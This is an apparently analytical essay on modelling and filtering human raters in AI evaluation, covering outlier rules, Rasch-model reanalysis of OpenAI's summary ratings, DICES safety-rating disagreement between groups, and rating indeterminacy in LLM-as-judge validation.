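Most projects don't model their raters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) surveyed papers that used people to evaluate long generated texts, and found that only 6% filtered out poor ratings and 22% had any procedure to ensure quality. Projects that do address poor ratings usually use a simple rule. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (Saupe, 2025) distinguishes hard methods, which discard an unreliable rater's data, from soft ones, which give it less weight.

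Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback*, used several hard rules to remove raters. Their raters graded AI-generated pictures of people wearing clothes as unnatural, slightly unnatural but acceptable, or natural. Each rater graded 50 pictures, five of which had an obvious answer. The researchers removed raters who failed these five, gave the same grade to more than 80% of the pictures, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60%. This reduced the number of ratings from 1,149,144 to 480,412.

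A strict but consistent rater can break two of those rules. Suppose the majority calls 35 of the 50 pictures natural, 10 acceptable and 5 unnatural. The strict rater agrees except that they reserve "natural" for the best three, so they call 42 pictures acceptable. They give 84% of the pictures the same grade and disagree with the majority on 64%, yet they never rank a picture above one that the majority graded higher. Hirakawa and colleagues then discarded questionnaires with low agreement. They report that average alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550, but it would have risen in any case because they had selected for agreement.

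Test questions are least likely to flag strict raters as guessers when the correct answer is at an extreme. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) sometimes showed annotators a request for a science essay with only one essay among the responses. The others were unrelated, such as a recipe or a cruise booking, so even the strictest rater would have ranked the essay first. If the expected answer is a middle grade, though, the question tests whether the rater shares the researcher's thresholds.

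The pass mark matters too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators had to pass 80% of the checks, and one who passed two out of three was excluded. With three checks, 80% means passing all of them, so someone who gets 5% of checks wrong would fail about one time in seven. Another annotator passed the checks but barely agreed with the others (average kappa of 0.13 on one question). Passing also no longer proves that a person did the work. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check that two language models passed.

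**Repeated items** can also make a strict rater look unreliable, even though they compare raters only with themselves. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a study of speech translation, placed five repeats in each survey of 630 items. Suppose raters A and B from the worked example, who have the same noise, each see an answer of quality 1.5 twice. A gives it the same grade both times with a probability of 96%, because it is far above A's threshold for "good". For B the probability is only 48%, because the answer is exactly on B's threshold. If most of the outputs are good, B will look erratic. Repeats also fail to catch someone who gives every item the same grade, because that person's grades always match.

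Counting near matches helps B but also lets guessers pass. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. A random guesser would be that close on 52% of repeats, and on 78% with a three-point scale, so it takes a fair number of repeats to tell a consistent rater from a guesser.

One rule for **dropping outliers**, from an international standard for video quality, counts how often a rater's score is at least two standard deviations from the item's mean. According to *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016), the rule removes a rater only if this happens on at least 5% of items and the extreme scores fall fairly evenly above and below the mean. A uniformly strict rater's extreme scores all fall below the mean, so the rule keeps that rater, and their low scores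 enter the average uncorrected. With four raters per item, the rule can't remove anyone. No score among four can be two standard deviations from their mean, because an extreme score also increases the standard deviation.

Another rule in these standards removes raters whose scores correlate below 0.75 with the average. A constant shift doesn't affect the correlation, but a short scale squeezes a strict rater's grades together, which can lower it. The six answers in the first table show this if we use A's grades as the average. Rater D put a worse answer above a better one but has a correlation of 0.75, so the rule keeps D. A very strict rater who calls the best answer moderate and the rest bad has a correlation of 0.55 and is removed, even though they never rank a worse answer above a better one.

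Tests of these rules can mislead because their results depend on the fake raters that the tester adds. Saupe describes two soft methods whose ranking reversed when the fake data changed from random scores scattered among real raters to whole raters who answered at random. He also found that the correlation rule looked the most stable of seven methods when he added spammers, but its error against the true scores was about twice that of the others.

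**Soft weights** do less damage when they are wrong, and they can be fair to strict raters if the model removes strictness first. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* subtracts each rater's bias and then weights each rater by one over their squared inconsistency, so a rater who is always one point low keeps full weight. But the model allows only one bias per rater. The strict picture rater above was one grade low on 32 pictures and agreed with the majority on 18. Subtracting the average difference of 0.64 leaves errors with a standard deviation of 0.48, which the model would count as inconsistency. Separate thresholds for each rater would solve this but would add more numbers to estimate.

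If a project must exclude raters, the evidence favors excluding very few. When Fleisig and colleagues ranked raters by MACE, by average kappa and by a third reliability score, removing more than about 5% of them moved the average grades away from those of the genuine raters, because the filters were removing honest raters who disagreed. On the survey of crowdworkers, where about one in five raters was a spammer, none of the three scores ever classified raters more accurately than a rule that kept everyone.

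## OpenAI's summary ratings: correcting for harsh and cautious raters

Harsh and cautious raters can distort grades even when nobody guesses. In 2020 OpenAI hired people to grade summaries of news articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers first graded some summaries themselves, then wrote instructions, ran a small trial and stayed available for questions. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a rater model to the hired raters' grades and got a different ranking of the summarizers.

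The summarizers are old and nobody would choose between them today, but they are still a useful example of the method because the ratings are public and correcting for differences between raters seemed to change which systems ranked highest.

Fifteen raters graded summaries from 19 sources: 17 language-model setups, the human-written reference summaries, and the first three sentences of each article. They used a seven-point scale to grade each summary's coverage of the important information, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish count 6,312 ratings. OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) shows that each record in the released data holds one rater's four grades for one summary, so the total is probably about 25,000 grades. Only 371 summaries, or about 6%, had grades from more than one rater.

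### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model compares neighboring grades. For a summary of quality $z$, it gives the log-odds that rater $j$ chooses grade $k$ over the grade just below it:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = z - d - r_j - t_{jk}.$$

- $z$ is the summary's latent quality.
- $d$ is the difficulty of the criterion. If raters give high grades for coverage less readily than for coherence, coverage has a higher $d$.
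- $r_j$ is the rater's severity, which applies to every summary and criterion.
- $t_{jk}$ is the rater's threshold between grades $k-1$ and $k$.

Log-odds of 0 mean the two grades are equally probable, and log-odds of 1 mean the higher one is 2.7 times as probable. Suppose a rater has a threshold of −1 between "bad" and "moderate effort" and a threshold of 1 between "moderate effort" and "good", and grades a summary of quality 1 on a criterion of difficulty 0. With a severity of 0, the rater chooses "bad" 6% of the time and each of the other grades 47% of the time. With a severity of 1, the rater chooses "good" only 21% of the time, and "bad" also 21% of the time.

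A separate severity term is redundant if a rater's thresholds can take any values, so analysts usually require each rater's thresholds to average zero. Severity then describes how strict the rater is overall, and the thresholds describe how the rater spreads grades along the scale.

The normal-noise model in the worked example divides the range of a rater's impressions into grades, so its thresholds must be in order. In the Rasch model, a threshold is only the point where two neighboring grades are equally likely. If a rater rarely uses a grade, the thresholds on either side of it can be in reverse order.

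The Rasch model also has no equivalent of $s_j$, the rater's noise. Suppose one summary gets a 7 from careful rater A and a 3 from erratic rater C, while another gets a 3 from A and a 7 from C. The normal-noise model would rate the first summary higher because it gives A's grades more weight. The Rasch model gives both the same quality, because when the same raters grade two summaries on the same criteria, only the total of the grades matters.

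An analyst can still detect C by measuring misfit. A common measure, described by Eckes and Jin (2021) in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, is the average squared gap between a rater's actual and predicted grades, scaled so that its expected value is 1. A rater whose value is well above 1 is more erratic than the model predicts, but the model doesn't reduce that rater's influence. In *A new item response theory model for rater centrality*, Qiu, Chiu and colleagues propose a model that estimates severity, centrality and inconsistency separately.

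### How thresholds reveal a cautious rater

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, but they contradict themselves about its direction. They first write that raters who avoid the ends of the scale have thresholds close together, but a few sentences later they write that a larger standard deviation indicates centrality. We can check which is right with an example in which three raters with a severity of 0 grade summaries of quality 0.

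| Thresholds | Standard deviation | Bad | Moderate effort | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| −2 and 2 | 2 | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| 2 and −2 | 2 | 47% | 6% | 47% |

The second rater tends to give the middle grade because widely spaced thresholds make that grade cover a wider range. The second description is therefore correct, and Eckes and Jin give the same explanation.

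The third rater, whose thresholds are in reverse order, nearly always chooses an extreme grade yet has the same standard deviation as the cautious rater. Anyone using the standard deviation should therefore also check the order of the thresholds.

OpenAI's instructions for grading accuracy could easily have produced reversed thresholds. Any unsupported statement, however small, capped a summary at 5, and a summary with no errors earned a 7, so raters had little reason to give a 6. Suppose a rater gives similar summaries a 5 ten times as often as a 6, and a 7 twenty times as often as a 6. The threshold for a 6 is then 2.3 above the summaries' quality, and the threshold for a 7 is 3.0 below it. The thresholds are reversed and far apart even though the rater followed the instructions. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimate one set of thresholds per rater for all four criteria, so this pattern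 would also affect how the model handles that rater's coherence grades.

Eckes and Jin use a more direct method, giving all raters the same basic thresholds and multiplying them by a centrality value for each rater. Values above 1 spread the thresholds apart, and values below 1 bring them closer together. This takes one number per rater, whereas a full set of thresholds on a seven-point scale takes five after fixing their average at zero. When they compared the two measures on exam essays, the correlation was 0.72 among 18 raters and 0.99 among 12, so the standard deviation is a reasonable guide when raters use all the grades. Some analyses, including *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), give every rater identical thresholds, which accounts for harsh raters but not cautious ones.

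### Agreement and Rater 10

On the summaries with more than one rater, weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say these values are low because most raters gave many 7s and few low grades.

Skew can lower kappa, but it can't explain the raw disagreement. The raters gave identical accuracy grades 68.5% of the time, and their grades were at least two points apart 22.6% of the time. The instructions may explain some of these gaps. Under them, a rater who notices a small invented detail should give at most a 5, while a rater who misses it may give a 7. That disagreement doesn't come from severity or centrality, and correcting for them would not show which rater had read more carefully.

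The severity estimates show that Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient and Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. The severe raters also gave fewer 7s than the others. Rater 10 had very widely spaced thresholds for many of the sources. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish single out this rater for closer examination, without applying a formal rule.

Rater 10 may be less severe than estimated, because centrality and severity produce similar ratings when most of the summaries are good. The cautious rater in the table rates a summary of quality 2 "good" 50% of the time, and a strict rater with thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 and a severity of 1.5 does so 42% of the time. The two differ clearly only on bad summaries. At a quality of −2, the cautious rater says "bad" 50% of the time and the strict one 95%. To tell the two kinds of rater apart, a project should deliberately include some bad summaries.

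### The new ranking

The two systems that gained most were trained on human feedback. OpenAI had asked people to choose the better of two summaries of Reddit posts, trained a second model to predict their choices, and then trained the summarizer to write summaries that this model scored highly. Neither system was trained further on news articles, whereas T5, a larger model from Google, had learned from human-written news summaries.

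Stiennon and colleagues reported these average grades for overall quality:

| Source | Average length in characters | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human references | 314 | 5.54 |
| OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 |
| Human feedback, 1.3 billion parameters | 166 | 4.86 |

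Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish averaged all four criteria and found the same order for the three best models: T5, then the model trained on news summaries, then the larger human feedback model. Both human feedback models moved above T5 and the human references when ranked by the Rasch model's quality estimates. They conclude that the raw ranking was misleading because some sources had lenient raters and others had harsh or cautious ones.

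Severity can change a ranking only if harsh raters grade some sources more than others. If a rater who is two points harsher than everyone else grades 10% of every source's summaries, every average falls by 0.2 and the order stays the same. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write that most raters graded all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which would keep the sources fairly balanced. (Given the number of records, this can be true for at most 315 of the 639 articles.)

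The smaller human feedback model scored 1.06 points lower than T5 on overall quality. One rater who was two points harsher than the rest could explain that gap only if the share of summaries they rated was 53 percentage points higher for the smaller model than for T5. Several harsh raters could together produce the same gap, but the allocation of summaries would still have to be very uneven.

Centrality probably explains little of the change either. In the larger of Eckes and Jin's two studies, adding centrality to a model that already included severity changed the 307 examinees' ranks by only four places on average. An average over hundreds of summaries should usually be even more stable than one examinee's result.

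Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a simpler model with no rater terms, using each summary's average grade rounded to a whole number. In the resulting ranking, the larger human feedback model rose from third to second among the machine summarizers, just behind T5. Correcting for raters cannot have caused that rise. It may have happened because the simpler model spaces the seven grades unevenly, which can legitimately change the order of averages, or because the researchers fitted that model separately to each source.

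### Nineteen separate scales

The Rasch model was also fitted separately to each source, so it produced 19 sets of quality estimates, each with its own zero. As with V-Dem's unlinked panels, you can't tell from one source's ratings whether its raters were harsh as a group or its summaries were poor.

Analysts often use the raters' average severity as the zero point of the severity scale. Suppose one rater grades only source X, another grades only source Y, and a third grades both.

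| | True quality | Raters' true severities | Estimated severities | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source X | 1.0 | 0 and 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Source Y | 1.5 | 1 and 2 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

Y is better but gets a lower estimate because its raters are harsher. The model has corrected for differences between raters within each panel, but not for the difference between the two panels. The problem shows in the severity of the rater they share, which is 0.5 in one fit and −0.5 in the other. Adding 1 to all of Y's estimates makes the two severities match and restores the right order. *linking and equating* (2014) describes the same effect in school tests, where the same question can look hard in an easy test and easy in a hard one.

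Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not report any such adjustment. They write that the numbers are not comparable between the raw averages and the two models, but that the differences in rank order are meaningful. Those differences are meaningful only if the 19 sources share a common scale within each model. Using the same raters would help only if the software calculated the same average severity for them for every source.

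The thresholds can move the zero too. If raters never give a source's summaries the lowest grades, some software drops those grades and makes the remaining thresholds average zero. That moves the zero up and lowers the quality estimates, so a good source can lose its lead because it received no bad grades. T5 had the highest raw grades of any model, so this could have lowered its estimates.

The model had little data for estimating each rater's habits. Dividing 6,312 records by 15 raters and 19 sources leaves about 22 summaries per combination, and the model has to estimate a severity and a full set of thresholds for each. Only about 20 summaries per source had more than one rater, and connecting all 15 raters takes at least 14 such links, even if no pair repeats. The paper also counts two raters grading different summaries of the same article as overlap, but this doesn't make them comparable,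 because the model estimates quality for each summary and has no term for the article. The fits may therefore depend on assuming that raters received equally good summaries on average.

The raters' severity and centrality varied from source to source. That could reflect real changes in how they graded, but small samples and a shifting zero point would produce the same pattern.

It would be better to fit all the sources together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried adding a term for the source but could not estimate that model, probably because raising a source's term by 1 and lowering all its summaries' qualities by 1 leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. But a single model doesn't need a source term. It could use all 19 sources to estimate one severity and one set of thresholds per rater, along with each summary's quality, which could then be averaged by source. This would describe the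 raters with 90 numbers instead of 1,710. It would assume that raters apply the same standards to every source, which seems reasonable if they don't know where a summary came from.

The alternative is to link the 19 fits afterwards. Winsteps' *Equating tests*, part of the manual for a widely used Rasch program, advises plotting two fits' estimates for the elements they share, discarding elements whose estimates clearly disagree, and using the rest to align the scales. Its rule of thumb is at least five shared elements of each kind. There are enough raters to meet this, but only four criteria.

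### A simpler explanation for the low grades

The human feedback models wrote summaries about half as long as T5's. Raters gave longer summaries higher grades, mainly because those summaries covered more of the article. For the larger human feedback model, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that an extra 100 characters went with an extra 0.87 points. If that trend held up to the length of the human references, the model's summaries would get a grade of about 6.5, compared with 5.54 for the references.

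OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* also reports that this model beats the references after controlling for length, so part of the new ranking appears without any correction for raters. But the estimate of 6.5 is a long extrapolation, because the model's summaries averaged 175 characters with a standard deviation of 30, and hardly any were close to 314.

Correcting for length also has a different purpose from correcting for severity. A short summary that leaves out something important deserves a lower grade for coverage. A developer may want to correct for length to estimate how good the model would be if it wrote more, but the summaries it actually wrote were still less complete.

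Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept and recommend repeating it with more ratings and more criteria. Their evidence that raters differed in severity is convincing, especially because several raters were lenient or severe across many sources. The evidence for the new ranking is much weaker, and I would not use that ranking to choose between the systems.

### How many ratings to collect and whom to flag

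Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output, with enough overlap that each group of raters shares some outputs with other groups. That may be too few for reliable significance tests. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even five to ten responses per item are not enough for many common metrics.

But if the aim is to rank systems on a fixed budget, it can be wasteful to give every output several raters. Suppose a project can afford $N$ ratings of one system and collects $m$ ratings per output. If $V_q$ is the variance in quality between outputs and $V_e$ is the variance of a single rating's error, the variance of the system's average is

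$$\frac{mV_q + V_e}{N}.$$

This is smallest when $m = 1$, because a new output provides more information about the system than another rating of an old one. The formula assumes errors are independent, but they aren't when a harsh rater grades many outputs. A sensible compromise is to have one person rate most outputs and several people rate a smaller set, so the model can estimate how raters differ.

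Eckes and Jin describe two ways to create that overlap with little extra grading. In one exam, two raters graded each essay, and one rater also graded two essays from each of the other 17 raters' workloads. In the other, all 12 raters graded the same ten essays, and most of the remaining essays had one rater. OpenAI could similarly have given all 15 raters the same few summaries from every source.

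Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters who fall below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th on severity or centrality, to decide who needs feedback or retraining. With 15 raters, the usual percentile formula always flags the highest and lowest person on each measure, however similar the raters are. With 1,000 raters, it flags about 50 people per measure, even if 200 raters grade badly.

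A limit based on the size of the effect would avoid this. For example, a project could flag a rater when the model gives a 95% probability that their severity changes a typical grade by more than half a point. The project could still keep a flagged rater's grades. When OpenAI trained its models to predict which summary people would prefer, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the others did not help.

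## Safety ratings of chatbot conversations: error or a real difference of view

OpenAI's raters were all meant to apply one written standard, so it was reasonable to adjust the harsh raters' scores. But people who judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe may disagree because they have different ideas of what is harmful. A statistical model that gives less weight to a rater who disagrees with the rest could then be discounting a real difference of view rather than an error.

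Much of the research on this problem uses DICES, a collection of safety ratings. Its creators built it because safety research had neglected differences between populations (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). In one part of the collection, 123 people from several ethnic groups each judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. Fleisig and colleagues looked for spammers in these ratings.

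### Differences between groups and between people

Individual raters can differ greatly in how readily they report harm. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, took five random DICES raters and 100 conversations. The raters had answered no, unsure or yes to six questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The gap between the most and least willing to report a problem was 2.49 on the log-odds scale. For any given conversation, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring answers were therefore 12 times as high for one rater as for the other. (The paper calls the rater who reported the fewest problems the most severe, although that rater was the most lenient towards the chatbot.)

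All five raters passed the usual test of misfit, so each seemed to apply a steady standard, yet pairs of them agreed only 28% to 63% of the time. Passing is weak evidence that they rated carefully, since someone who answers no to nearly everything can pass without reading. Niu and colleagues also report a reliability of 0.99. This measures how well the model can tell the raters' severities apart, not how well the raters agree, so a high value means the raters are not interchangeable. Niu and colleagues conclude that the raters fall into at least ten distinct levels of severity, although there were only five raters.

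Studies have reached different conclusions about which groups of raters differ. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzed 1,340 conversations, each rated by 60 to 104 people, and found that the effect of race or ethnicity depended on gender and on how severe the content was. In *PluriHarms* (2026), race or ethnicity did not predict harm ratings on its own. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But together, the selected traits and their interactions explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings, so a person's background is a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular prompt.

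### Using the scale differently or seeing more harm

Suppose one group grades every conversation a step higher than another group does. The first group may find the conversations more harmful, or it may perceive the same harm and use higher grades for it. The threshold model can't be used to distinguish these explanations, even with more ratings of the same kind, because lowering all of a group's thresholds by one unit has the same effect on its grades as raising the harm it perceives by one unit.

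Asking raters a different question can sometimes help separate a real difference of view from a difference in how they use the scale. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), Japanese listeners gave higher ratings than the other two national groups for both positive and negative descriptions of the music, and used the ends of the scale less. They are unlikely to have found the same music both more pleasant and more unpleasant, so the natural explanation is that they use the scale differently.

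Safety surveys can also compare each rater's answers to two questions. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people to rate AI-generated images from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found them and how harmful other people would find them. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher ratings than men on both kinds of question, but the difference between women's two ratings was smaller than the difference between men's. If women had added the same amount to every rating, the two differences would have been equal. The result rules out only this simplest kind of scale difference, because unevenly spaced thresholds between rating levels could still produce it.

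Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tried to separate differences in how groups use the scale from differences in how they perceive safety. They checked whether a group's higher scores go to worse items. This requires a reference that sorts items into safe and unsafe, for which they used either trained raters who follow guidelines or the crowd raters outside that group.

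Their first measure, monotonic precision area (MPA), asks whether each step up the scale makes an item more likely to be unsafe. Let $p_s$ be the share of items with score $s$ that the reference calls unsafe. On a scale from 0 to $K$,

$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left(p_s - \max_{j \le i} p_j\right),$$

where $M$ is the largest value the sum can take, and a negative result counts as zero. A score lowers the total if its items are safer than those with a lower score.

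The second measure, weighted recall area (WRA), is

$$\text{WRA} = \sum_{s=0}^{K} P(\text{score} < s \mid \text{safe})\; P(\text{score} = s \mid \text{unsafe}).$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties earn nothing.

Here three imaginary groups score ten images from 0 to 2. Experts rank the images from least to most harmful and call the last five unsafe.

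| Group | Five safe images | Five unsafe images | MPA | WRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Q (low thresholds) | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| R (different view) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

R disagrees with the experts about the fifth image, which it rates as more harmful than three images they call unsafe. Q never rates a less harmful image above a more harmful one, but its thresholds are so low that it gives most of the images the top grade. Q's MPA is nearly as low as R's, and its WRA is lower than R's. So a low value on either measure can come from how a rater uses the scale or from a different view, and someone has to look at the images to find out which.

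On real ratings of AI-generated images, the groups with the lowest values depended on who supplied the reference. When trained raters supplied it, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to that of other groups. When the crowd supplied it, Black groups had the lowest values on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a crowd's judgment may not capture harm as historically marginalized groups perceive it, and that the guidelines may have covered those groups' concerns better.

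The paper warns against using the measures to exclude groups, but it also proposes choosing the raters with the highest values within each group to improve safety training based on guidelines. That would favor the members of each group whose ratings differ least from the guidelines, so a panel drawn from many groups could still contain little disagreement.

### When a minority's view becomes noise

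Mishra and colleagues object to models that place every item on one latent scale, "reducing pluralistic variations to misfit or residual error". Such a model can greatly reduce a rater's weight even when the rater disagrees about only a few items. Suppose a rater is as consistent as the others, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, but sees two units more harm than they do in a fifth of the conversations, such as those that mock a religion. The other raters determine the scale, and the model adjusts this rater's thresholds for the average difference of 0.4. The remaining errors have a variance of 0.89 instead of 0.25, so the rater's weight falls to 28% of each other rater's.

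That lower weight applies to every conversation, including the four in five that everybody agrees on. Adding raters who share the majority's view would reduce the model's uncertainty about the disputed conversations, but the minority would find its ratings no more acceptable.

A rater who consistently disagrees with the others may still share their view of harm. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misunderstood tasks, ambiguous rules and differences in values. A rater may mistakenly judge the user's dangerous question instead of the chatbot's reply, which better training would fix. If a rule bans offensive language without mentioning quotations, the project should clarify the rule. Only a difference in values requires deciding whose judgment should count. Ambiguous rules and differences in values can be hard to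 separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

To find out why raters disagree without asking them to explain their ratings, Oesterling and colleagues train a simple model to predict each rater's labels from a list of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, that may appear in a text. Comparing two raters' models can show that one rater reacts to any mention of a weapon. When the labels came from language models, the predictions were right more than 80% of the time. In this method, a concept can only make a text less safe, so it can't directly represent a rater who considers a chatbot's response safer because it includes a warning.

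One reply to the objection about noise is to estimate thresholds by group, as V-Dem does by country. A group that grades everything higher would then no longer look unreliable. But the model would treat the whole gap as a difference in scale use and remove it, which is wrong if the group really sees more harm. Group thresholds also wouldn't help the rater in the example, who differs on one kind of conversation.

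**Separate answers for each group** preserve that kind of difference. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE, the model of guessing described in the search-result section, so that each item has one true label per group. In this model, a rater who isn't guessing gives their own group's label, so disagreement with another group does not count against them. In simulations with 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority, NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

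The simulated raters behaved as the model assumes, agreeing fully within each group except when they guessed, but real groups don't agree that closely. The model also needs enough raters from each group. With five labels per item and a 20% minority, about three quarters of items have at most one minority label, which is too few to tell whether the rater guessed. *NUTMEG* has no thresholds either. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a model that combines several group answers with a shift and a stretch for each rater, which could represent both differences of view between groups and differences in how raters use the scale.

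Some disagreements may disappear if quality is treated as having several dimensions. One person may call a reply unsafe because it is biased and another may call it safe because it is accurate, without disagreeing about its bias or its accuracy. Niu and colleagues report that the six DICES questions measure more than one dimension, but their evidence is weak. The largest pattern in the variation their model left unexplained accounted for 27% of that variation. With six questions, that corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 1.6, and their own guideline treats values below 2 as support for a single dimension.

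They also interpret the average correlation of −0.14 between the residuals as a sign that raters saw some harms as opposites. But removing a common factor from six questions tends to produce an average of about −0.2 anyway. Separate questions about separate harms are still sensible, but this analysis doesn't show that the raters needed them.

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to report the distribution, for example that 60% of raters called a reply safe and 40% called it unsafe. This shows readers that the reply is disputed, but not whether the 40% have a low threshold for calling replies unsafe, hold a different view or tend to guess. Filtering out raters can also distort the distribution. In tests by Fleisig and colleagues, CrowdTruth, a method that scores raters by their agreement with others, quickly reduced the variety of answers to each item as it removed more raters.

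### How many raters a reproducible result needs

A distribution of views is hard to estimate from the usual three to five ratings per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) asked how many ratings it takes to show that one AI system predicts people's ratings better than another. They simulated the comparison by resampling DICES. They drew ratings for systems A and B from the same pool as the human ratings, then changed a fraction of B's at random and tested whether A's lead was statistically significant.

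In one version, they drew a set of raters and kept those people's ratings of every sampled conversation. In the other, they drew new raters for each conversation, which ignores that a strict rater is strict throughout.

| What the test compares | Share of B's ratings changed | Ratings needed, same raters throughout | Ratings needed, new raters each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common grade | 30% | 5,000 (40 per conversation) | 5,000 (40) |
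| Most common grade | 20% | not reached with 50,000 | 25,000 (20) |
| Distribution of grades | 30% | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (40) |
| Distribution of grades | 20% | 2,500 (100) | 1,000 (80) |

Ignoring the raters' habits makes results look more reproducible than they are. The effect was larger for a set of social media comments that people rated in batches of 20. Treating each batch as the work of one group of raters raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 when the test compared the most common grades, and from 500 to 1,000 when it compared distributions.

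The earlier formula favored one rating per output because it was meant to estimate a system's average quality, but a single rating can't show how people disagree about a particular conversation.

However, the best number of raters per conversation in the table may not be the best in practice. A thousand ratings at 100 per conversation cover only ten conversations. That was enough in the simulation because B's errors were spread at random, so any ten conversations would reveal them. A real system may fail on a topic that the ten conversations don't include. Pandita and colleagues also tried no more than 100 raters per conversation, so the best number could be higher.

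### Items with more than one defensible rating

A rater may think that both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable, depending on how they read the instructions, and choose one only because the form requires it. Even a large panel's ratings may not show this. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and propose asking each rater for a response set, meaning every rating they consider reasonable.

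Suppose half the raters call a comment toxic and half do not. Each rater may be sure of their answer, or they may all find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. The forced choices are the same in both cases, but 50% of raters consider "toxic" reasonable in the first case and 100% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can reveal the response sets, meaning the answers raters find reasonable, only if the form tells raters what to do when several answers seem right. A "maybe" option works if the instructions say to choose it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. The "unsure" option in DICES could also work with such an instruction, but it would no longer represent a middle degree of harm.

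To measure the effect, they tested eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Ten times per item, they asked each model both to pick one answer (a forced choice) and to list every answer it considered reasonable (a response set). The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When a model gave the negative answer about a summary's fluency, the chance that it also considered the positive one reasonable ranged from about 10% to 53% across models.

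The human ratings in these tasks were all forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the response sets. They assumed that a person who chose the negative answer would also find the positive one reasonable with some probability $\beta$, and repeated the analysis for a range of $\beta$ values. If 40% of people call a comment toxic and $\beta$ is 0.3, then 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58% consider "toxic" reasonable. A filter that removes comments when at least half of people consider "toxic" reasonable would now remove this one.

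In the researchers' main toxicity example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the forced choices, but its decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with the simulated human decisions than Mistral Small's. Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets but the second worst by forced choices. The size of such reversals depends on $\beta$, which the researchers held constant for all items in a task, although real people are probably more torn over borderline comments than over clear ones.

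Projects may not need to collect response sets for every item, since a sample of 100 items with both kinds of rating was enough to estimate $\beta$ and choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. If a project has only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's distribution of ratings with the human one, using a measure that heavily penalizes a judge for rarely giving an answer that many people chose. This worked nearly as well as response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

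### Answers without a preference

Describing a rating as the product of a response set assumes that the person has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some feedback records no stable preference. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that people often answer political questions they have no opinion about, and give a different answer when asked again. Other answers reflect preferences that people form on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

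In PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies, one person scored the same exchange, a greeting of "Hello" and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the *PluriHarms* data, another person rated one request about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and rated a similar request in different words 0.

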